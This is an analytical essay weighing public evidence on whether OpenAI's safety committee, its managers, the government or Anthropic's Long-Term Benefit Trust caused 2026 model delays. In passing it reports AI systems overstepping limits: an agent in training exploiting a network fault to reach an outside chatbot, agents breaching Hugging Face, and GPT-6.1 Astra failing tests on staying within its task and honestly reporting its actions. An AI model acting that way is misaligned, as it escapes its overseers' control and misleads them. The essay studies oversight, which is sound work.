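Kolter, who chairs the committee, said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested" a delay. He said that "many other times" it asked for information or more data before its final review, which "wound up actually causing a delay." Not For Private Gain paraphrases him as also testifying that the committee had met no pushback.

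The two claims need separate tests. Kolter explicitly described only the requests for data as causing delays, although the formal requests sound more impressive.

### What the committee can do

OpenAI's board formed the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations. That September, OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee that could, "along with the full board," delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Five months later, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* described this authority as the committee's own, without mentioning the full board. That may be a shorter description of the same arrangement. But if the full board had to approve a delay, Sam Altman would have taken part in the decision as a director, making it harder to attribute the delay to the committee alone.

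The February 2025 update also described two earlier points at which a launch could stop. A Safety Advisory Group, drawn from several parts of the company, assessed each model's risks and advised OpenAI's leadership. Company policy barred the release of any model that still scored above "medium" risk with safeguards in place. Either could have led management to postpone a launch before the committee discussed it.

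OpenAI's nonprofit and the state signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on October 27, 2025. This agreement and its Delaware counterpart turned the committee's authority over releases into the contractual right described earlier. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that this right will remain in force after the stock market listing the company reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner.

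When the agreements came out, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony partly answers this criticism, because it is evidence that the committee has used its power. It would fully answer the criticism only if the company had wanted to do something other than what the committee decided.

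The dates of the two formal requests are not public, but they matter because the committee's authority has changed. Before September 2024 the committee could only make recommendations. From then until October 2025 its authority rested on OpenAI's own policy, and since then it has rested on a contract. Not For Private Gain cited the testimony as evidence that OpenAI is complying with the 2025 agreements. But if both requests came before October 2025, they are not evidence of how OpenAI treats the committee's new contractual right.

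### Members and staff

The committee had four members in September 2024: Kolter, the Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. All four were still directors of the nonprofit two years later, though it is unclear from OpenAI's recent announcements whether all of them remain on the committee. All but Kolter also sat on the corporation's board.

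D'Angelo also has commercial ties to OpenAI. Quora's chatbot platform, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that he personally owned shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring.

Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, announced that he would attend the corporation's board meetings as a non-voting observer. If the four earlier members all remain, the committee now has five members, three of whom also sit on the corporation's board.

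Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on evaluating advanced models for the U.S. government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He may be more willing than his colleagues to oppose a launch. But the announcement gave the committee no new power, and he joined too late to explain anything described in the previous May's testimony. If the committee now requests more delays, Christiano might not be the reason, because the models are also becoming more dangerous.

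The committee has few visible resources of its own. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists access to the corporation's employees among the support the company must give the nonprofit. The agreement for this support is not public. At the trial, Kolter confirmed that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier.

The nonprofit has enough money to staff the committee. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the nonprofit's tax filing, which valued its stake in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The nonprofit hired more people in 2026, but there is no public sign that any of them work for the committee.

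The committee has no testers of its own, so it usually sees the same worrying results as the executives. This makes it more likely that those results caused both the committee's concerns and any delay. The committee also has to ask OpenAI's staff to run any further tests, which takes time, so its requests for data could delay launches.

The committee also depends on those staff to speak freely. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who wrote to the committee and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They disputed the reasons for their firing, so they are not neutral. But if they are right, the committee may hear about problems later than it used to, or not at all.

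### How far to trust Kolter

Kolter was a defense witness, and ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers were presenting their case that week. Some parts of his testimony are more credible than others.

He is a very good witness to what the committee did. He chaired it, he testified under oath, and minutes could expose a false count of its formal requests, so it is reasonable to treat the two requests as nearly certain. The words "sort of formally" leave some doubt about what form the requests took. The committee may have invoked its power to stop a release or written a letter asking executives to wait.

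Kolter is a weaker witness to what management intended. As the committee's chair, he can observe the corporation's board meetings under the 2025 agreements, so he may have heard launch plans there. But executives could have changed those plans privately, and he may not have had the same access when the committee made its requests.

His main interest is in the committee's reputation, and therefore his own, because a safety committee that had never delayed anything would look as if it existed for show. In September, Not For Private Gain listed six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, and he is not among them. His testimony also helped OpenAI's defense. It may still be true, but OpenAI's lawyers would have wanted the jury to hear about the requests whether or not the requests had changed a launch date.

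As quoted, Kolter did not name the models or give the dates, reasons or lengths of the delays. Not For Private Gain left out some words between his two claims. The omitted words might clarify what he meant by a formal request, but they probably don't explain when or why the committee acted, because the group complained that it lacked those details.

### Testing the two claims

The table applies the five hoop tests to both claims.

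| Test | Two formal requests | Requests for data |
|---|---|---|
| Did the committee know in time? | Yes, since it asked for a delay | Yes, since it had not finished its review |
| Did management have to listen? | Yes, if the requests came after September 2024 | Yes, if the launch had to wait for the final review |
| Did management's plan change? | Unknown | Yes, according to Kolter, but no launch plan is public |
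| Did the committee act before the change? | It acted before the release, but perhaps after management had changed its plan | Probably, if the missing data held up the review |
| Did the change match the request? | Unknown, because neither the requested nor the actual delay is public | Unknown, but the delay should have lasted about as long as it took to collect and review the data |

Neither claim clearly fails a test. The formal requests pass the knowledge test and probably the power test. The other three tests depend on what management planned just before each request, which no public source establishes.

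The formal requests also lack a smoking gun. If the committee met no pushback, its own files probably contain no written objection from an executive, though executives may still have complained to one another.

It is clearer how the requests for data could delay a launch. Suppose OpenAI plans to launch a model on June 10, and the committee asks on June 3 for another test. Staff deliver the results on June 14, the committee finishes its review on June 16, and the model comes out on June 17. The request delayed the launch by a week if everything else was ready on June 10, but not at all if the servers weren't ready until June 17. A launch immediately after the review would suggest that the company had been waiting for the committee, especially if this happened several times.

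Kolter could see directly when the committee asked for data and when it finished its review, but he would have known less about whether the servers were ready. His claim that the requests caused delays is therefore fairly good evidence, though he may have assumed that a later review always meant a later launch.

A delay caused by a request for data counts as an intervention even if nobody on the committee wanted it. But it is poor evidence that the committee would stop a launch if executives objected, because executives may accept an extra week of testing much more readily than an order to wait until a problem is fixed.

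### Why was there no pushback?

The lack of pushback could mean that executives deferred to the committee or that they already wanted the delay. At least two other explanations would also fit.

Committee members and executives may have argued by phone for a week before the committee made its formal request, which it did only after the executives gave way. The request itself would then have met no pushback, even though the committee had changed management's plan.

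Committee members may also have formally asked for a delay only when they expected executives to agree, and let other launches go ahead despite their doubts. In that case, the lack of pushback would reflect the members' caution. To check this, a researcher would need to know which launches the committee worried about but did not try to delay.

Executives who are about to lose a launch date sometimes object, so the absence of pushback is slightly more likely if management had already decided to wait. It is therefore weak evidence against an intervention by the committee, although OpenAI's supporters might cite it as a sign that oversight works well. It would be evidence for an intervention if records also showed that executives had planned to launch the next day and gave up the date as soon as the committee asked.

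### How often do boards oppose managers?

A reader needs a starting probability before weighing this evidence. The closest research is probably *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), by Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach. They examined detailed minutes of board and committee meetings at 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a substantial stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on only 2.5% of the issues they discussed. They asked for further information or an update on 8%, and took some initiative on about 8%. Boards did at least one of these in 63% of meetings.

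Kolter described a similar pattern, with two formal requests for delay and many requests for data. But the Israeli figures are only a rough guide to OpenAI. They cover all kinds of business, including routine approvals, while OpenAI's committee reviews major releases that may be dangerous, so its members may disagree with management more often. Directors of partly state-owned companies may also defer to executives more or less than directors of a fast-growing AI developer do. And minutes omit plans that managers dropped before the meeting.

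Formal dissents are an even worse measure, because directors usually settle their disagreements before a vote. A committee could also vote unanimously for a delay that every executive opposed.

The 2.5% figure is a share of all issues, including the great majority on which a board asks for nothing. Kolter described two occasions when the committee formally asked for a delay, so the figure can't serve as the probability that one of those requests changed a launch date. The starting probability has to be based on how often the committee would ask for a delay against management's wishes, compared with how often it would ask when management had already decided to wait.

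### Working out the probability

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reviews of major models, management has already decided to postpone 200 launches and plans to go ahead with the other 800. If the committee formally opposes 2.5% of the 800 planned launches, it makes 20 requests that conflict with management's plan. If it also makes a formal request in 10% of the 200 postponed cases, it makes another 20 that don't conflict. Half of its 40 formal requests then conflict with management's plan, so the starting probability is 50%.

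Bayes' rule can then account for the lack of pushback. Suppose the chance of no pushback is 50% if the request conflicted with management's plan and 95% if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.50 / 0.95, or about 0.53, which lowers the probability of a conflict from 50% to 34%.

Kolter's description of the requests, by contrast, supports the claim that the committee delayed models. He offered them under oath as examples of such delays, which he would have been less likely to do if he knew that executives had already decided to wait. But he may not have known, and he had an interest in the committee looking effective. A likelihood ratio of 2 seems reasonable, and it raises the probability to 51%.

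The table gives low and high values for each input. The last column shows the result when only that input changes and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Probability that a request changed the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reviews in which management had already decided to wait | 40% | 20% | 10% | 28% to 70% |
| Chance of a formal request if management still planned to launch | 1% | 2.5% | 8% | 30% to 77% |
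| Chance of a formal request if management had already decided to wait | 50% | 10% | 2% | 17% to 84% |
| Chance of no pushback if the request conflicted with management's plan | 30% | 50% | 80% | 39% to 63% |
| Likelihood ratio for Kolter's description | 1 | 2 | 3 | 34% to 61% |

"Low" and "high" refer to the resulting probability, so some percentages are larger in the "low" case than in the "high" case. All the inputs are judgments. Only the 2.5% comes directly from the minutes study, which covered different companies. The calculation assumes that executives complied with any request that conflicted with their plan, and that nothing else would have delayed the launch as long, so the results are probably a little too high.

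The third input matters most. A formal request is strong evidence of a disagreement if the committee makes one only after informal requests have failed, but it is weak evidence of who wanted the delay if the committee routinely puts agreed delays in writing, perhaps to give the company a formal record. The range for this input is wide because nothing public indicates which practice the committee follows. Someone who knew the practice could narrow the answer considerably without seeing any launch plans.

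Using all the low values gives a probability of about 1%, and using all the high values gives about 99%. Few people would choose either set, but the gap between them is a good reason not to treat 51% as a finding. The public evidence does not show whether a particular formal request changed a launch date.

It is somewhat more likely that at least one of the two requests delayed a model. If the requests were independent, the middle values would give a probability of 76%. But both came from the same committee, which probably followed the same practice each time. If it put one agreed delay in writing, it may well have done the same with the other. The probability is therefore between 51% and 76%.

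The claim about data requests is stronger because Kolter described many of them. If there were five requests, each with an independent 30% chance of having delayed a launch, the probability that at least one did would be 83%. At 10% each, it would be 41%. Kolter said directly that the requests caused delays, which makes the higher figure more reasonable, so the committee probably delayed at least one model by asking for data. The delay may have been only a few days.

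### The annual report

Not For Private Gain expected OpenAI to publish the first of its required annual reports on its mission around late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December, so it cannot be used to check Kolter's account.

Even a report published on time might not have helped. Not For Private Gain's summary of the agreements does not mention any duty to list the committee's decisions in the report, though the group has asked OpenAI to include them. If a future report omits them, the omission will be weak evidence about whether the committee intervened, because OpenAI may prefer to keep launch plans and safety problems private.

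A report that only repeated Kolter's count of two formal requests would add little either. OpenAI would probably have taken the number from Kolter or from the minutes he relied on, and nobody seriously doubts that the requests took place. The report would be useful if it gave the launch date management was planning on the day before each request.

### Which records would settle it?

Some of the missing evidence is probably easy for OpenAI to find, since only two formal requests are involved.

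| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| The full transcript of Kolter's testimony | Whether he named models, described the delays or explained what "sort of formally" meant |
| The nonprofit board's written consent setting out the committee's authority | Whether the committee could order a delay itself |
| The committee's minutes and both formal requests | What it asked for, when and why |
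| The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations on the same models | Whether OpenAI's own staff had already advised waiting |
| The launch schedule for each model, with its history of edits | Whether management still planned to launch when the committee acted |
| Executives' messages to one another in the days around each request | Whether they had wanted to launch, and why they agreed to wait |
| A dated list of requests for data, with the dates of the replies, final reviews and launches | Which launches were waiting for the committee |

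The launch schedules and executives' messages matter most for the formal requests, because they are the best evidence of what management intended just before each request. For the data requests, the dated list would be enough to identify the launches worth investigating.

Government investigators might obtain some of these records. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in late September. California's November lawsuit names both the nonprofit and the corporation as defendants, so the state may be able to demand the committee's papers. In October, the Federal Trade Commission also demanded documents from OpenAI about safety incidents, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

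But these investigations focus on incidents such as the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, and both formal requests came before Kolter testified in May. Investigators who ask only for records about the breach could miss the requests. The attorneys general have a better reason to ask about them when checking whether OpenAI is honoring the 2025 agreements, and they can do so at their regular meetings with the company.

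OpenAI could also answer most of the question without revealing a model's weaknesses. For each of the committee's two formal requests, it could publish the date of the request, the launch date management was planning as of the day before, the delay the committee asked for and the date the model came out. Christiano wrote when he joined the board that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." Outsiders cannot yet judge the two requests that way.

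## Who held back OpenAI's Astra models in 2026?

The published quotations from Zico Kolter's testimony in May 2026 give no dates for the delays he described. A few months later, OpenAI slowed its work on a new family of models called Astra and then canceled the release of one of them. This time it published dates, reasons and some test results, but it has revealed very little about the Safety and Security Committee's part in the delays.

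### From the breach to GPT-6.2

The slowdown began after the Hugging Face breach in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that immediately after the breach, the company stopped using its most advanced models for research that let them run code or reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that in early August, a member of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security."

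On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests that its unreleased Astra might have "Critical" hacking ability, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue.

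On August 18 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, according to its September 1 post, *Path to Astra* (2026). In the post, OpenAI also announced that Astra did reach the Critical level and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3.

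Another pause began on September 20, when an agent in training exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the work after two and a half hours. It did not resume training or evaluating its most capable models until October 1, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

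During that pause, on September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as thezvi noted in *AI #195*.

### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out three steps, and management carries out the first two. The Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee then "provides oversight of these decisions."

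"Oversight" could mean that the committee approves a decision beforehand or only hears about it later. Under the 2025 agreements with the attorneys general, the committee could have stopped the launch of GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Astra, but perhaps not a training run.

The April 2025 version of the framework, which predates the finding about Astra by almost 16 months, also sets rules for safeguards. A model with High capability in an area such as hacking must have strong safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability must also have them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be enough.

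OpenAI acted on August 7 without being sure that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet California and European law, also says that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

### Whom did OpenAI credit?

OpenAI gave reasons for most of these decisions, but it seldom identified who had made them.

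| Date | Decision | Reason OpenAI gave | Who acted or spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Pause Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | Test results and the Preparedness Framework | "We" |
| August 18 | Disclose the two-week pause and keep the largest run on hold | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's possible Critical ability | "We"; the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, briefed reporters |
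| August 28 | Restart the largest run | New safety and security requirements were in place | "We" |
| September 3 | Release GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards reduced the risk enough | "We" |
| September 28 | Confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra would not be released | It fell short in safety and alignment tests | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems |

The posts of August 7, August 18 and September 1 do not mention the board committee. Neither does OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra. The account of internal use in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the safeguards to the framework and to "we."

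Jain gave the most specific explanation. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted her as saying that the model was an improvement in some ways but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized task and telling users accurately what it had done. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI attributed the decision to its researchers' concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had "chosen not to release" the model because of safety concerns.

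OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 18 post about how the company controls models from training to release, does mention the committee. According to 日本時事新聞's account of the post, the Safety Advisory Group may review decisions at each stage, and the committee oversees them. The 2025 framework had already set out this standing role, and the description does not link the committee to any decision about Astra.

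OpenAI's silence about the committee in August and September is weak evidence that the committee did not force the delay. In July, the company had mentioned the committee's oversight of the Hugging Face review, so it was willing to name the committee when that suited it. Suppose there was a 40% chance that OpenAI would have named the committee in at least one of the August and September statements if the committee had forced the delay, and a 15% chance if it had not. The likelihood ratio for silence is then 0.60 / 0.85, or about 0.71, which lowers a starting probability of 20% to 15%. The statements are not independent, so this ratio applies once to all of them together.

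### A real delay with an unknown cause

OpenAI almost certainly held back Astra. It wrote in August that the new security requirements had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research," and in September that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Publicity was probably not the only motive, since OpenAI could have got good publicity for less money.

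But this evidence does not show who wanted the delay, because the cost would have been the same whether the committee demanded the safeguards or Altman chose them. If OpenAI was 90% likely to announce a delay in either case, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's view of who caused the delay.

The length of the delay is also uncertain, because OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra. It released the model 27 days after the August 7 announcement. If the planned release date was later than August 7, the finding delayed the launch by less than four weeks, though the pause after the Hugging Face breach may already have pushed that date back.

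### Testing the rival explanations

The framework's rule, which was written in advance, fits the August 7 decision well. OpenAI cited the rule, and the new restrictions applied specifically to Astra. OpenAI had already required monitoring during training and evaluation that involved tools, and on August 7 it extended that requirement to every use of Astra with tools. This extension is probably the clearest effect of the finding.

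The rule cannot explain the start of the slowdown, because OpenAI began restricting research in July, before it suspected Astra was Critical. It also doesn't easily explain the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. The framework's thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, while Jain's complaint was about honesty and staying within a task. OpenAI may have had another written standard for these qualities, but it has not published the pass mark that the model missed.

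Even in August, managers had to decide what the rule required. They could resume work once they had specified adequate safeguards, but the framework does not define these in advance. OpenAI began introducing stricter controls when it announced the finding, so development never stopped completely. A more cautious company could have read the same rule as requiring a full halt.

Test results from OpenAI's staff were almost certainly necessary for both the August 7 restrictions and the September cancellation. Before OpenAI declared Astra Critical, its evaluators had seen it find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. Without the poor alignment results, OpenAI would have had little reason to abandon GPT-6.1 Astra weeks before its planned launch.

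The framework lets leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so the company could have launched even after staff reported the same results. The group's recommendation for GPT-6.1 Astra is not public. If it recommended a launch and leadership refused, executives deserve more of the credit for holding the model back than if they accepted advice to wait.

OpenAI's leadership may have chosen to hold the models back. Altman had become publicly more willing to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that he had described OpenAI's unreleased models as showing "various degrees of misalignment." At a September staff meeting, he discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A chief executive who is already considering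 a pause is less likely to need a committee to force one. But executives often support slowing the whole industry while hoping to keep their own launch dates, so these remarks are only modest evidence about a particular model.

The safety measures OpenAI proposed on September 28 also relied on managers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported that several senior managers would review these documents and that each should be able to veto a run. Its examples were a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, so any veto would have come from within management.

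The board committee probably knew about Astra before its release, since leadership is supposed to brief it on major models, but no public document shows what it asked for or when. It is very unlikely to have ordered the first stop on September 20, because the company halted the work within hours and the committee's members are part-time directors. It had time to influence how long the pause lasted, but there is no evidence that it did.

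**Government pressure.** A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans to delay Astra. If so, OpenAI planned the delay before telling the government, which is fairly strong evidence that the government did not directly request it. The official might have wanted the government's new testing program to look voluntary, but the administration had not hidden its involvement in an earlier launch that summer. OpenAI may still have delayed Astra because it expected officials to object (an anticipated reaction).

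Members of Congress were also applying pressure. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office, described growing efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. That pressure affected every large AI company, so it is weak evidence about why OpenAI chose particular dates.

California did not sue until November 16, so the lawsuit itself cannot have caused the earlier delays. But OpenAI could have foreseen legal trouble as soon as its agents broke into Hugging Face. Legal advice from July or August would be the best evidence that this expectation contributed to the delays.

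OpenAI's possible stock market listing gave it reasons both to delay and to launch, because either another breach or a canceled product might frighten investors. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, and that OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra just before its annual developer event. Some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. These drawbacks make it less likely that the cancellation was a publicity stunt.

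A shortage of computing power is another possible explanation, and it has received too little attention. Siddiqui reported that demand for GPT-6 Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. If GPT-6.1 Astra needed even more computing power, OpenAI might have struggled to serve it in October. The training pause could also have left too little time to correct the model's faults. Neither possibility contradicts Jain's account, because a company may cancel a model that failed its tests more readily if the model would also have been hard to launch.

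The evidence best fits a combination of these explanations. Staff found serious problems, and leadership acted on them despite the downsides, in one case under an existing rule. The committee might have strengthened leadership's resolve or demanded the delay, but the public evidence can be explained without assuming either.

### The government and GPT-5.6

OpenAI's previous major launch shows what evidence of outside influence can look like. In June 2026 two White House offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners before a wider release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Altman told employees in a memo that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model." OpenAI agreed and postponed the wider launch.

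Holmberg (2026) reported on July 8 in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House had cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with executives, and that OpenAI would release the model the next day. OpenAI had publicly objected to this kind of process, arguing that it should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them.

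The government is not a governance body in the sense used here, but the same five hoop tests apply to its request. The results are very different from those for the committee and GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Test | The government and GPT-5.6 | The committee and GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Did it know in time? | Yes, officials had previewed the model | Probably, but no briefing is public |
| Did management have to listen? | Probably, since the government had just restricted Anthropic's models | Yes, it could halt a release |
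| Did management's plan change? | Almost certainly, since OpenAI objected to the limits | Yes, but there is no evidence that the committee changed it |
| Did it act before the change? | Yes, according to a source familiar with the matter | Unknown |
| Did the change match the request? | Yes, a limited release and then a wider one after clearance | No request is public |

Management's objections are also close to a smoking gun. Suppose there was a 50% chance that OpenAI would complain both to employees and in public if the request had changed its plan, and a 5% chance if it had already wanted a limited release. The likelihood ratio would be 10, which would raise the probability that the request changed the plan from a starting value of 50% to 91%.

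The government very probably caused some of the delay, but two points make it harder to say how much. Altman objected to the arrangement as a long-term policy, and he may have found a single short delay acceptable. Axios' source also said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release before the government acted against Anthropic, so a limited launch may already have been under discussion.

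The lack of similar traces from the committee does not show that it did nothing about Astra. A White House request involves officials in several offices, any of whom might talk to reporters, and a company can win sympathy by complaining about government interference. Executives have much less reason to complain publicly about their own directors, and a committee of about five people can keep a secret more easily. The GPT-5.6 evidence is a good model for what to look for in OpenAI's private files, where an executive who disliked a committee's demand might have been just as frank.

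### Credit for a rule adopted in advance

Directors could claim some credit for the August delay even if they did nothing that month. If the board had approved the Preparedness Framework, including the rule about Critical models, and management later obeyed it, the board's approval would have changed the decision. A rule can be particularly useful because directors and executives agree to it before anyone knows which launch it will delay, when caution requires little sacrifice.

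The board would deserve this credit only if its approval made the rule stricter than management would have made it alone, or prevented management from weakening it. The rule must also have made management do something in August that it would not have done anyway. If directors approved a staff proposal without changes, they only ratified it, even if it later worked well.

Little is public about how much directors shaped the rule. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that that year's version of the framework created the Safety Advisory Group to help leadership and the board prepare for safety decisions. The companion *Frontier Governance Framework* lets the Safety Advisory Group, several named executives and "executive leadership" propose updates to it. Material updates go to the board committee "for oversight," but the document does not mention the committee approving them. If OpenAI handles the Preparedness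 Framework the same way, the committee may have had little to do with writing the rule.

The evidence on whether management needed the rule is better, and it is not very favorable to the board. OpenAI slowed its research in July, before the rule applied, and canceled GPT-6.1 Astra for faults that the framework's thresholds do not cover. Its managers were apparently willing to accept delays without the rule. The rule may still have made the August restrictions stricter or started them sooner.

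The board deserves some credit only if directors strengthened or protected the rule and management would otherwise have done less in August. If a reader puts the chance of the first at 25%, and the chance of the second given the first at 40%, the chance that the board deserves some credit is 0.25 × 0.40, or 10%. These numbers are illustrative, but the result cannot be higher than either probability.

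It also matters who can change the rule. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but Axios reported that it withdrew this commitment in February 2026. OpenAI was still applying its own framework to Astra when it announced in August that it was rewriting the framework. If executives can rewrite a rule without the board's consent, following it is largely their own choice. But if they need that consent and expect directors to refuse, the board deserves credit for keeping the rule in force.

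Drafts of the framework would show whether directors had added the rule or tightened it, and messages from August 2026 would show whether the rule affected the decision about Astra. The best evidence of the board's influence would be an executive writing that Astra's training should continue but that the framework forbade it and the directors would never agree to an exception. If executives discussed only the danger of another breach and never mentioned the framework, the rule probably made little difference. When OpenAI rewrites the framework, it could make the next such claim easier to check by publishing management's first draft alongside the version the directors approve.

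## Can the influence of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust be traced?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works mainly by choosing directors, who then vote with other directors on matters that executives bring to them. To show that the Trust changed a decision, a researcher therefore usually needs evidence about several people and several steps. A claim about the influence of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may require evidence about only one request and one launch date, because that committee can stop a release itself.

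### What the Trust can do

Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on October 26, 2026, and became a public company on November 19. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust holds a special class of stock that has no economic value but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, which is four of the seven directors (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). The Trust has no vote on other stockholder matters. The seven co-founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the vote on those matters, which include the election of the other three directors.

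The Trust may not be able to choose a majority of the board on its own. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, noted that the company's proposed charter has additional approval requirements for one of the seats. If someone outside the Trust must approve that director, the Trust can fill only three of the seven seats alone.

Anthropic phased in the Trust's power to elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the company's outside lawyers published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described a five-member board on which the Trust would elect one director, then two, then three. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years.

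The Trust is also entitled to advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gave two examples from the company's certificate of incorporation: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring most of the company's shares. Notice gives trustees time to object, or to ask their directors to object, but does not let them veto the action. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the Trust can block important decisions. That is true if its directors vote together as a majority, or if the decision is one of the few that need the trustees' own approval.

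In 2023 Anthropic expected most amendments to the Trust to need the trustees' agreement, but it included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without that agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the concern that investors could use such a provision to override the trustees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that a different group, the founders and employees together, can overrule the Trust. If so, the people who can overrule it include the managers it is supposed to check.

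Few outsiders can go to court if Anthropic or the trustees ignore the trust agreement. Sharma reported that stockholders can sue to enforce it only if they have held at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. The trustees, the company and the founders' entity have separate rights to enforce it.

### Which directors did the Trust choose?

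| Director | Who elected them before the listing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps (resigned May 2026) | The Trust | The Trust's chair |
| Reed Hastings | The Trust | The Trust's chair |
| Vas Narasimhan | The Trust | Anthropic's announcement |
| Chris Liddell | Probably the Trust | Inference |
| Daniela Amodei | Probably common stockholders | Inference |
| Dario Amodei | Common stockholders | Published analysis of the certificate |
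| Yasmin Razavi | Preferred stockholders | Published analysis of the certificate |

In January, Neil Buddy Shah, the Trust's chair, credited two departing trustees with "appointing board members like Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings" (Anthropic, 2026). In April, Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to its board, and that Trust-appointed directors now formed a majority.

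A majority of seven is four, so the Trust must have appointed someone besides Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment in February, it did not say who had chosen him. The writer loops inferred by elimination that the Trust had. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, first drew the same conclusion but later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, its president, as the fourth. If Kingston is right, the Trust's majority in April included a member of management. Both writers reasoned from the same announcement, and a list of directors by class of stock would be much better evidence than either inference.

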